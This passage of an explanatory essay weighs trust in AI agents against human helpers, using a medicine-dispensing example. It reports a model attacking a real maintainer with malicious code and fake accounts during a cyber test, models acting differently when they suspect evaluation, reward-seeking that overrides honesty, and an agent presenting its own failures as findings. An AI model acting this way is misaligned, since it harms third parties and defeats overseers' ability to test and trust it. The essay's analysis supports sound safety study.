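In a further experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of the problems, whether they were easy or hard for humans. Humans solved 78% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Half the participants had an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and the others had a neutral "black box". When participants then chose a policy for 20 more problems, 34% of those with the humanlike AI used it for all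 of them, compared with 15% of those with the black box (p = 0.016). A smaller share of the humanlike AI's users chose the best policy (55% against 73%).

Dreyfuss and Raux infer that a humanlike appearance encourages projection. People who think of the AI as a clever person would conclude from its success on hard problems that it must be better at the easy ones too. This is plausible, though the black box might simply have made people trust the AI less. A general loss of trust would show up mainly on the easy problems, because the AI's advantage on the hard ones was too large to miss. Over-adoption was also an easy mistake. Someone who divided the 30 easy problems evenly between humans and the AI would expect about 12 successes from humans and 10 from the AI, a difference that chance could hide. Using the AI for everything meant losing only about one correct answer in 20.

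The last experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions but sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither advice on whether to install it in the front or the back nor advice on baby food answers the question, but a person could much more easily make the first mistake. The researchers took pairs of real answers that parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable, and showed the reasonable errors to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to 454. Trust fell by 75% more in the second group. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose the chatbot. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second, or roughly 15 people and six, went on to use it.

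Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who gave up on it because of a bizarre error probably lost something. Bizarre errors are also less dangerous than plausible ones in one respect, because they are easier to notice. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once that something has gone wrong, but could easily follow wrong advice about car seats if it sounded sensible. For the same reason, you might worry less about a software agent that once answered a question about tablets with the swimming pool's opening hours than about one that got a dose wrong by half a milligram.

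People don't always trust a machine less for failing at easy tasks than for failing at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But they averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

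One explanation is that these participants saw all ten results and a summary, with the errors in an obvious place, so they could learn where the tool failed instead of guessing from how people fail. In Dreyfuss and Raux's beliefs experiment, participants saw only one result, which is closer to your position when the agent makes its first mistake.

Users also seem to expect a machine's ability to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to estimate how another person or an AI system would do on trivia about art history, video games, cities and maths. Without feedback, they expected the AI to get three more of the 12 questions right than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one type of question to another. Someone who assumes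 this will be too quick to infer from a machine's record on one topic that it will do well on the next.

### When a better model does worse

Wrong expectations of this kind can make a more capable system less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the *human generalization function*, their term for how people's beliefs about where a model will succeed change after they see it answer something else. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these generalisations, covering questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged. For instance, a correct answer in college physics might change what they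 expected in elementary maths, but not in Japanese literature.

Vafa and colleagues compare two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. The second is at least as good at every task, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics.

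Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers. She gives the second model all 30 questions and gets 20 right and ten wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. If wrong answers do more harm, as they do with blood thinners, she is better off with the weaker model.

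The researchers found roughly this with the models of the time. Larger models did better on the questions people would have chosen to give them when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people who had seen a little of what the models could do became overconfident in them.

The scores of ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 are too old to judge current systems by. But the tasks that are difficult for models still differ from those that are difficult for people, though the pattern is changing. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models the small tasks that economists use to make participants in experiments work for their pay. The models averaged 100% on addition, which economists had treated as one of the demanding tasks, and 27.2% on counting the zeros in a large grid, which requires only patience from a person. In November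 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick tried a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. He reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its ability is still uneven, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

The research group Epoch AI has found some of these gaps by giving models tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results as it would an employee's. In one example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A researcher who could design the rest of the experiment would probably have noticed the mistake, so a manager used to human researchers might not have checked for it.

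A single score for ability can hide such differences. Epoch also combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Their successors were roughly level on the index, but they differed when Epoch compared them in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the standard for an employee's work on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. None of the six models in the comparison fully met the standard on any task.

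Two graduates with the same exam marks can differ that much in their first job, so this isn't peculiar to machines. The index averages a large number of tests and still failed to predict a 17-point gap in the kind of work people actually want done, though Epoch's tasks come from one organisation. You would learn more about how well the company's medicine agent reads the clinic's letters from a few dozen real letters it had read correctly than from being told that it runs on the model with the highest score.

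### After a mistake

People tend to judge a machine more harshly than a person for making mistakes, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. In a series of studies from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed people forecasts of things like students' success on business courses. Those who had seen an algorithm make errors became much less willing to rely on it, even when it had beaten the human forecaster they chose instead.

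Part of this may be suspicion of anything new. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 594 people about a college that had tested how well it could identify applicants who would fail to graduate. In every version, the decision-maker missed 16 of 30 such applicants. The versions differed in whether a human officer or an algorithm had made the errors, and in which of the two the college normally used. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious and worrying the errors were.

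| Average severity of judgement | Algorithm erred | Human erred | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans normally do the job | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms normally do the job | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

When algorithms were the norm, the bias against them shrank by more than half, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. Their view of the algorithm hardly changed. Part of this effect may be rational. Tariq and colleagues described the normal method as ten years old and used by 85% of the field, and long use by many people is some evidence that a method works.

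The Dietvorst result is harder to excuse, because those participants had also seen the algorithm succeed. A mistake should lower your estimate of a machine's reliability, sometimes by a lot, but you are usually choosing between the machine and another helper, who also makes mistakes. If the agent has misread two letters in 100 and the neighbour has misread five, the agent's two mistakes are no reason to prefer the neighbour, unless the agent's mistakes are more dangerous.

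People also hold one machine's mistake against other machines. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services. An algorithm in Arkansas, for example, had wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care. The researchers found that people who hear about one algorithm's failure are quicker to expect failure from another algorithm than people who hear about one official's failure are to expect it from another official. They call this *algorithmic transference* and trace it to a belief that algorithms are all much the same. That belief is often false, since agencies build their own systems or buy them from different contractors.

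Blame for one assistant's misconduct can also spread to its whole group. In the first study in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant that either did its job normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Misconduct by a chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbot assistants about as much as misconduct by a human lowered their moral opinion of human personal assistants. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and people judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, the misconduct made people think worse of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

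The second study changed both the name and the size of the group, so we can't tell which change mattered. Part of the asymmetry is also reasonable. You have met thousands of people, so one more dishonest person barely changes your view of humanity, but if you have used four AI systems and one behaves badly, that is a quarter of your evidence. Generalising from one AI to all of them is still a mistake when the systems have little in common, but how much they have in common is a factual question, and some share nearly everything.

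### Copies and second opinions

If your father's agent is a copy of the agent in another household, with the same instructions, and that agent misreads a letter from his clinic, your father's agent will probably misread it too. Copies share their weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how a model responds. No two care workers are that alike, even if they trained together.

This can be a great advantage. The neighbour has followed four changes of dose in her life, while copies of the agent may have followed 10,000 between them. If none made a mistake, an error rate much above three in 10,000 is unlikely. No human helper could build up such a record. But a larger record doesn't make the past cases more like the new one. If the other households' clinics all send typed letters and your father's consultant writes his by hand, the 10,000 successes may be less relevant than they seem.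 The copies also have to be doing the same job, since agents running on the same model behaved very differently in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town.

Copies are much less useful as second opinions. Suppose you ask three advisers whether a dose is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 10% if they are copies that make identical errors.

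| | Three independent advisers | Three copies with identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio when all three say "safe" | 729 | 9 |

The last row assumes that each adviser is equally accurate about safe and unsafe doses. Agreement among independent advisers is then overwhelming evidence, while agreement among copies is worth no more than one copy's answer. In practice, copies of a language model can give different answers because they generate text with some randomness, so asking twice may catch an occasional slip, but not a misunderstanding they share.

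Many organisations may be in this position without noticing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a 2021 formal analysis by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which institutions that all adopt the same model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. If the clinic, the pharmacy and your father's dispenser all used the same model, their three checks on a dose might catch no more errors than one check would.

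Using models from different companies reduces this problem less than you might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of 14,042 questions with four possible answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. So as models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

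Shared errors don't prove that models have copied one another or learned from the same material. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more than expected because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people fall for those too. This matters a great deal if you want to understand where the errors come from, but much less if you only want to catch the agent's mistakes, because a second model that is fooled by the same letter won't warn you, whatever the reason. A pharmacist might be fooled too, but she may be less likely to make the same mistake because she learned her trade differently.

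### Versions

The neighbour who comes round on the second Tuesday will be the one you briefed, but the agent might not be, because its company can replace the model overnight and keep the same name, voice and icon. The old record then belongs to the previous model, and how much of it still applies depends on what the company changed.

Epoch's results give some idea of how much a single update can change a model's performance. In October, Hong and colleagues reported the same average score, 65%, for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, the next version of Claude Fable scored 82%, while the next version of GPT-6 Astra stayed at 65%. If the tasks were similar both times, only the Claude update improved the average, and you could not have told that from the version numbers. Even when the average stays the same, a model may have become better at some tasks and worse at others, which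 matters to someone who needs it for only one of them.

The old record is still useful after an update, because a company seldom starts from nothing and usually wants the new version to do whatever the old one did well. But it is weaker evidence for anything unusual, such as a handwritten letter, until somebody has tried the new version on it. You could also ask the company not to update your father's agent until you get home. People change too. If the neighbour has just started taking sleeping pills, last spring's 60 doses are a weaker guide to what she will do at eleven at night.

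## Does good behaviour under observation show how a trustee acts unobserved?

You were in the house last spring when the neighbour gave your father his tablets, and the company tested the software agent before selling it. For the next two weeks, nobody else will be in the kitchen. If someone skips a tablet, your father may not notice, so he couldn't tell you on the telephone. Being unobserved differs from a new dose or a handwritten letter because a trustee who notices that nobody is watching may have a reason to behave differently.

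Plato gave the problem its classic form in the *Republic*, where Glaucon tells of a shepherd, usually called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone with the ring would do much the same, because people are just only when they can't get away with injustice. He wants Socrates to show that justice is worth having for its own sake, but if his claim is right, you couldn't learn what a shepherd would do with the ring from years of watching him behave well. Glaucon then imagines a perfectly unjust man whom everyone thinks just. This man's record would look better than that of most honest people, because they take less trouble over appearances.

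Ordinary concern for reputation is milder, and most people have some. A neighbour who wants others on the street to think well of her will bring your father soup, and she may be sincere. But her concern for her reputation protects him only when others would find out how she treated him, and nobody on the street will hear about it if she doesn't give him his tablet at ten at night.

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier proposed testing a trusting relationship by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. If you rely on the neighbour's affection for your father, you can tell her so, and it may even strengthen her affection. If you rely on her false belief that there is a camera over the kitchen table, telling her would ruin the arrangement. Even if the camera is real, hearing that it is your only reason for trusting her would encourage her to find out what it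 can't see. The test also applies to what she relies on, which might be that you never count the tablets.

Baier meant this as a test of whether a relationship is morally decent. It also helps in judging evidence, because motives that survive disclosure tend not to depend on an audience. But you still have to find out which motive the neighbour has.

### What gives people away

Pretence is hard to keep up. Someone who is kind to your father only to impress you has to remember to be kind whenever you might hear about it, and sooner or later she will forget or misjudge who is within earshot. She also has little attention left for appearances when a pan is boiling over and the telephone is ringing, so how she speaks to him then is better evidence of how she treats him when you are away than her manner over tea with you.

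Over the years you also see by accident how a neighbour behaves. You came back early for your umbrella, a friend of your father's looked through the window, or a parcel she could easily have kept turned up on your doorstep. She couldn't have known which of these moments you would learn about, so she would have had to behave well in nearly all of them to leave the impression she did.

A lapse doesn't necessarily show that someone's usual good behaviour is an act. The theology students who hurried past a man slumped in a doorway may have been sincerely kind the rest of the time. If the neighbour snaps at your father while the pan boils over, you learn something useful about how she behaves under pressure, but her patience on other evenings may still have been real.

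### A hundred good trials

Suppose you watch a helper, either a person or a program, give 100 doses. Beforehand, you think there is a 60% chance that the helper always acts well, a 10% chance that the helper acts well only when watched, and a 30% chance that the helper is careless and gets 5% of doses wrong, whether watched or not. All 100 doses are correct.

The first two kinds of helper were certain to have a perfect record. The careless one had a chance of 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a perfect record gives 0.6, 0.1 and about 0.0018. Dividing each of these by their total gives the new probabilities. The last two rows of the table also assume that a helper who acts well only while watched gets half of the unwatched doses right.

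| | Before the trials | After 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts well | 60% | 85.5% |
| Acts well only while someone is watching | 10% | 14.2% |
| Gets 5% of doses wrong | 30% | 0.3% |
| Chance that the next watched dose is right | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| Chance that the next unwatched dose is right | 93.5% | 92.9% |

The trials have practically ruled out carelessness. But the odds between the first two hypotheses are still 6 to 1, because both predicted the same results, which makes the likelihood ratio between them 1. The chance of pretence has risen slightly, because the pretender hypothesis gained some of the probability that the careless one lost. Another thousand perfect doses would raise it to its limit of one in seven, and more successes under observation cannot lower it.

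After a perfect record, you should be slightly *less* confident about the unwatched doses than you were before the trials. The record rules out a careless helper, who would have got 95% of those doses right and so would have been safer to leave alone with your father than the pretender. This result depends on the invented figures. If the pretender got 90% of unwatched doses right, your confidence would rise from 97.5% to 98.6%.

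Ten checks would be stronger evidence than the 100 trials, but only if the helper doesn't know about them. Suppose the helper thinks you have stopped checking, but you count the tablets on ten evenings and the number is always right. A pretender who gets half of unwatched doses right would pass all ten checks about once in a thousand attempts, so the chance of pretence falls from 14.2% to about 0.02%.

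### What behaviour leaves open

Even a trustee with no wish to deceive can be unpredictable in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an agent's past decisions can reveal about its future ones. Their assumptions favour the observer. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results, and the agent always chooses what its model of the world ranks best. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the conditions where people have observed it.

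They give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It wants as many patients as possible to recover, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. Then it has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that the AI might have, which agree perfectly about ordinary patients:

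| Share of patients the AI expects to recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either model | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the second drug, on the first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the second drug, on the second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The AI gives ordinary patients treatment B whichever model it has. With the second drug, it still gives B if it has the first model but switches to A if it has the second. You can't tell from the old cases which it will do, because the models differ only on patients whose blood pressure was poor until a drug improved it, and the old cases include no such patients.

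Past behaviour does sometimes settle the matter. In a simple case like this one, the smallest possible advantage that the AI could see in B over A, once everyone's blood pressure is good, is:

P(good blood pressure and recovery, on B) + P(good blood pressure and no recovery, on A) − 1

If the result is above zero, you can be sure that the AI won't choose A. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, so you can't be sure. Suppose instead that nearly all the observed patients had good blood pressure, and the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6. The result would be 0.5, so you could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A. You can predict what an agent will do in a "new" situation if that situation was common among the cases you saw.

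For the helper in the kitchen, "nobody is watching" takes the place of "good blood pressure". If you watched almost every recorded case, both probabilities are close to zero and the result is close to −1, the value it would have if you had seen nothing. Real systems also make mistakes and don't always choose what they rank best, so they may be harder to predict than the agents in this proof.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents that can respond to the test itself. It calls two hypotheses about an agent's values *normatively indistinguishable* if they predict exactly the same observations during a test, even though they may predict different conduct elsewhere. The proof assumes that the test is finite, that the tester sees only behaviour, and that the agent can detect some signal connected with being tested, such as the way testers phrase their questions.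 It also assumes that some of the possible agents use that signal. Under those conditions, passing the test shows only that the agent is one of those that would pass, some of which may behave badly afterwards.

An agent may behave well during a test because it is cunning, or because it has learned to behave well only on material that resembles the test, and nobody could tell which during the test itself. Through ordinary training alone, Santos-Grueiro also got a small language model to comply perfectly when a prompt openly marked the situation as an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this.

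The theorem is close to a truism, since results that two hypotheses predict equally well can't decide between them. It rules out certainty, but tests are still useful because any failure is informative and careless agents can be eliminated. An agent's signal that it is being observed will also often be imperfect. Suppose the helper has an even chance of recognising each of your ten tablet counts, and behaves well whenever it does. It would pass all ten only about 6% of the time, and the chance of pretence would fall from 14.2% to 0.9%. Varied checks give much stronger evidence than repeated ones, because checks that share a telltale feature may all be recognised together. If the helper had an even chance of recognising either all ten or none, the chance of pretence would fall only to 7.7%.

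Behaviour also reveals some facts about an agent much more readily than others. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a simple game world. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". The researchers trained other programs to identify the characters from more than a million recorded steps of play.

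These programs identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. The best of them identified the belief system 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Motivation is easy to see because a character that wants wealth keeps picking things up. The belief system is harder to identify because a character may help a stranger out of kindness, in expectation of a favour, or to gain an ally. The programs recognised "chaotic evil" characters most often, at 59%, which suggests that bad conduct is more revealing than good conduct.

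When you trust the neighbour, you rely on something closer to a belief system than to a taste for speed, so the 34% is the more relevant figure. But it may exaggerate the difficulty, because Llama plays villains poorly. When a warden offered one "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule think Llama's safety training was probably responsible. Even a perfect judge of character would have trouble identifying a supposedly evil character that behaves decently. The programs also did worse on characters played by other language models, so the exact percentages apply only to this experiment.

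### When a model suspects a test

This problem arose in practice in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

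During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation without internet access to find out whether an honest mistake explained the model's behaviour. They edited its summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue the task, it went on attacking in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

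What the model said about an attack was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI. The researchers think training may have rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

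Mythos 5 doesn't resemble the helper who behaves well only while someone is watching, since it misbehaved in the middle of a test. The difficulty comes with the models that behaved better. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also examined the models' written reasoning to see why a model had stopped short:

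| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
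| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have perfect scores of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to. Its score therefore gives you little reason to expect restraint from a more capable successor, or from the same model on an easier target.

Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but there is another possible explanation for its score. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently tell whether those models improved or became better at recognising this kind of test. You would have the same doubt after 100 perfect doses in your kitchen.

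Newer models show even more signs of test awareness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes its safety testing, reports more signs that the model knows when someone is evaluating it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in November 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for such signs inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The effect matters because test awareness is no cause for concern if the model does what it would have done anyway.

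A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look less trustworthy than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it may have made some of its attacks believing it was playing a game. Those attacks still broke its instructions. Mythos 5 wrongly called a real maintainer simulated, so a model's claim to know that nothing is real is a weak excuse.

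Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests, which is evidence against the simple picture of a model that behaves well in tests and badly outside them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, with a correct description improving its results and an incorrect one making them worse. The models that did worst in the tests, relative to ordinary use, also guessed the purpose wrongly most often.

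This is reassuring about those six models in those situations, because people depend on them in ordinary use. But it is still a problem if a model behaves differently depending on what it thinks a test is for. A software agent that thinks the company is testing its speed might skip a confirmation it would normally ask for, while one that thinks the company is testing its caution might ask for confirmations it would never ask for in ordinary use.

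### Doing what the grader rewards

A model can learn to behave well only when observed, even if it has no secret plan. During training, a person or program grades the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its designers wanted, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the designers wanted.

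To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on its own invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders preferred one style of code and that users or developers preferred another. The second learned the reverse. The researchers then measured the gap between how often the two copies used a given style. For example, if the copy taught that graders liked the style used it 80% of the time, and the other copy used it 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour.

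They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small. To check the method, they also applied it to a model that another team had deliberately trained to exploit its grader. That model's gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version.

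Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task by any means. The early version's honesty depended on this much less. A perfect honesty score from the late version would mainly have shown what it believed about its grader. Such honesty would also fail Baier's test, since it might disappear once the model learned that nobody was grading it.

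The training run left out safety training, so these results don't establish how far any released model seeks rewards. They do show that the tendency can grow during training meant only to make a model more capable.

### The same doubt about people

You could raise the same doubt about everyone you know. Watching a neighbour give doses, however many times, can't show whether they are devoted or pretending perfectly. If that were enough reason to reject the software agent, you would have to reject the neighbour too.

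The logic is the same for both, but the starting probabilities can differ. You would probably give the neighbour less than a 10% chance of being a pretender. If you started at 1%, with 69% for "always acts well" and 30% for carelessness, 100 perfect doses would leave the chance of pretence at 1.4%. A low starting probability is reasonable because you have some evidence of how people act when nobody is watching. Many people have keys to other people's houses, and the owners would eventually notice if things kept disappearing. Pretending is also hard work, so few people keep it up for years.

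This doesn't refute Glaucon's argument, because some people do keep up the pretence of good conduct. A job with unsupervised access to painkillers may also attract a disproportionate number of such people. The neighbour who had stolen painkillers through twenty years of apparently good conduct would have passed every trial conducted under observation.

Both parts of the answer are weaker for the agent. Nobody has known this version for years, and you have no general knowledge of how medicine agents act when they think they are alone. Comparisons with ordinary use, like Hsu and Arnesen's, come closest to that knowledge. They can be encouraging, but six other models are a small sample for judging this one. Pretence may also be easier for a machine, since a reward-seeking model that pretends is just doing what its training rewarded.

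Pretence is risky for a machine too, because it has to tell tests apart from ordinary use to exploit the times when it isn't watched. It gets caught if it mistakes a test for ordinary use, and it misses its chance if it behaves well because it mistakes ordinary use for a test. The risk falls as models get better at recognising tests and rises as tests come to look more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes one attempt to make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations with an earlier model.

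The starting figure also means something different when the agent is copied. If 10% of neighbours are pretenders, nine households in ten are safe. With a 10% chance that the agent is a pretender, all 400 households that use it are probably safe, but if it is one, they may all have the same problem. So if another household catches its copy skipping tablets when nobody seemed to be watching, you have good reason to ring the company before your flight.

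## What is the trustee's own word worth?

On your third night away, you get a message: "He's had his ten o'clock tablet." You weren't there to see it, and your father can't remember. If the neighbour sent it, you will probably go to sleep. It is less clear that you should do the same if the software agent sent it.

Most of what anyone knows, including their own date of birth, comes from what other people tell them, which philosophers call *testimony*. Philosophers disagree about why it is reasonable to believe testimony. On some of their answers, a machine's words can be as good a reason for belief as a person's, while on others they give no reason for belief unless a person vouches for them.

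### Three views of testimony

*Testimony and Trust* (Faulkner, 2020) traces the oldest answer, the *reductive* view, back to Hume. On this view, people are so often mistaken, biased or dishonest that you may believe the neighbour only if other things you know make it likely that she is right this time. You might know, for example, that she was in the room, that she can read a label, and that she has told you the truth before.

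On the *non-reductive* view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, you are entitled to believe what people tell you unless something counts against it. You can believe the neighbour's message without first judging it to be a good one, as long as you haven't judged it to be a bad one. A similar default entitlement lets you trust a driver to stop at a red light.

Richard Moran's *assurance* view is based on what the neighbour does when she tells you something. He uses a pair of cases from Paul Grice, in which you either show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X or draw him the same scene. Mr X would learn something from the photograph even if he found it lying on a table, but he learns nothing from the drawing until he works out that you want him to believe it. In the same way, an empty compartment in the pill dispenser is evidence whether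 or not anyone wants you to see it, but the neighbour's message gives you a reason to believe it because she is asking you to take her word. Moran adds that by asking this, she takes responsibility for your being right. If you wrote back asking for a photograph of the empty compartment, she might well be offended, because you would be treating her as an instrument to be checked instead of taking her word.

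But a neighbour who forgot the tablet can lie and give you the same assurance in the same words. It seems that you need either evidence that her assurance is genuine, which is the reductive view again, or a right to assume that it is, which is the non-reductive one. Faulkner thinks trust offers a third option. If you trust her, you presume that she will tell you the truth because you are relying on her for it, and this presumption makes it reasonable to accept her assurance. Whether you may presume more than the evidence supports is a separate question.

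Jennifer Lackey objects that people trust only those they have grounds to think honest, and that those grounds alone seem to justify the trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran and others now also require the speaker to be reliable. Lackey replies that it is then unclear what the assurance contributes.

The trustee's word at least helps explain why her statements are reliable. Faulkner points out that when people's statements are reliable, it is normally because they have decided to tell someone what they know. A neighbour who expects you to hold her to her word will look in the pill dispenser before she writes that your father has taken his tablet. Her assurance also determines who is at fault if you are wrong. If the tablet is actually under the fridge, you have a complaint against her if she told you he had swallowed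 it, but the mistake is yours if you inferred that from a photograph of the empty compartment.

The table adds a fourth view, *reliabilism*, on which all that matters is whether believing this kind of message usually leads to the truth.

| View | Why you may believe the neighbour | What it leaves for the agent's message |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive | You have evidence that she gets such things right | The same, if you have such evidence about the agent |
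| Non-reductive | You may believe people unless something counts against it | Unclear, since the entitlement was meant for speakers who know things and usually say what they think |
| Reliabilist | Messages like hers are usually true | The same, if messages like the agent's are usually true |
| Assurance | She has taken responsibility for your being right | Nothing, unless somebody takes responsibility for it |

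### Promises

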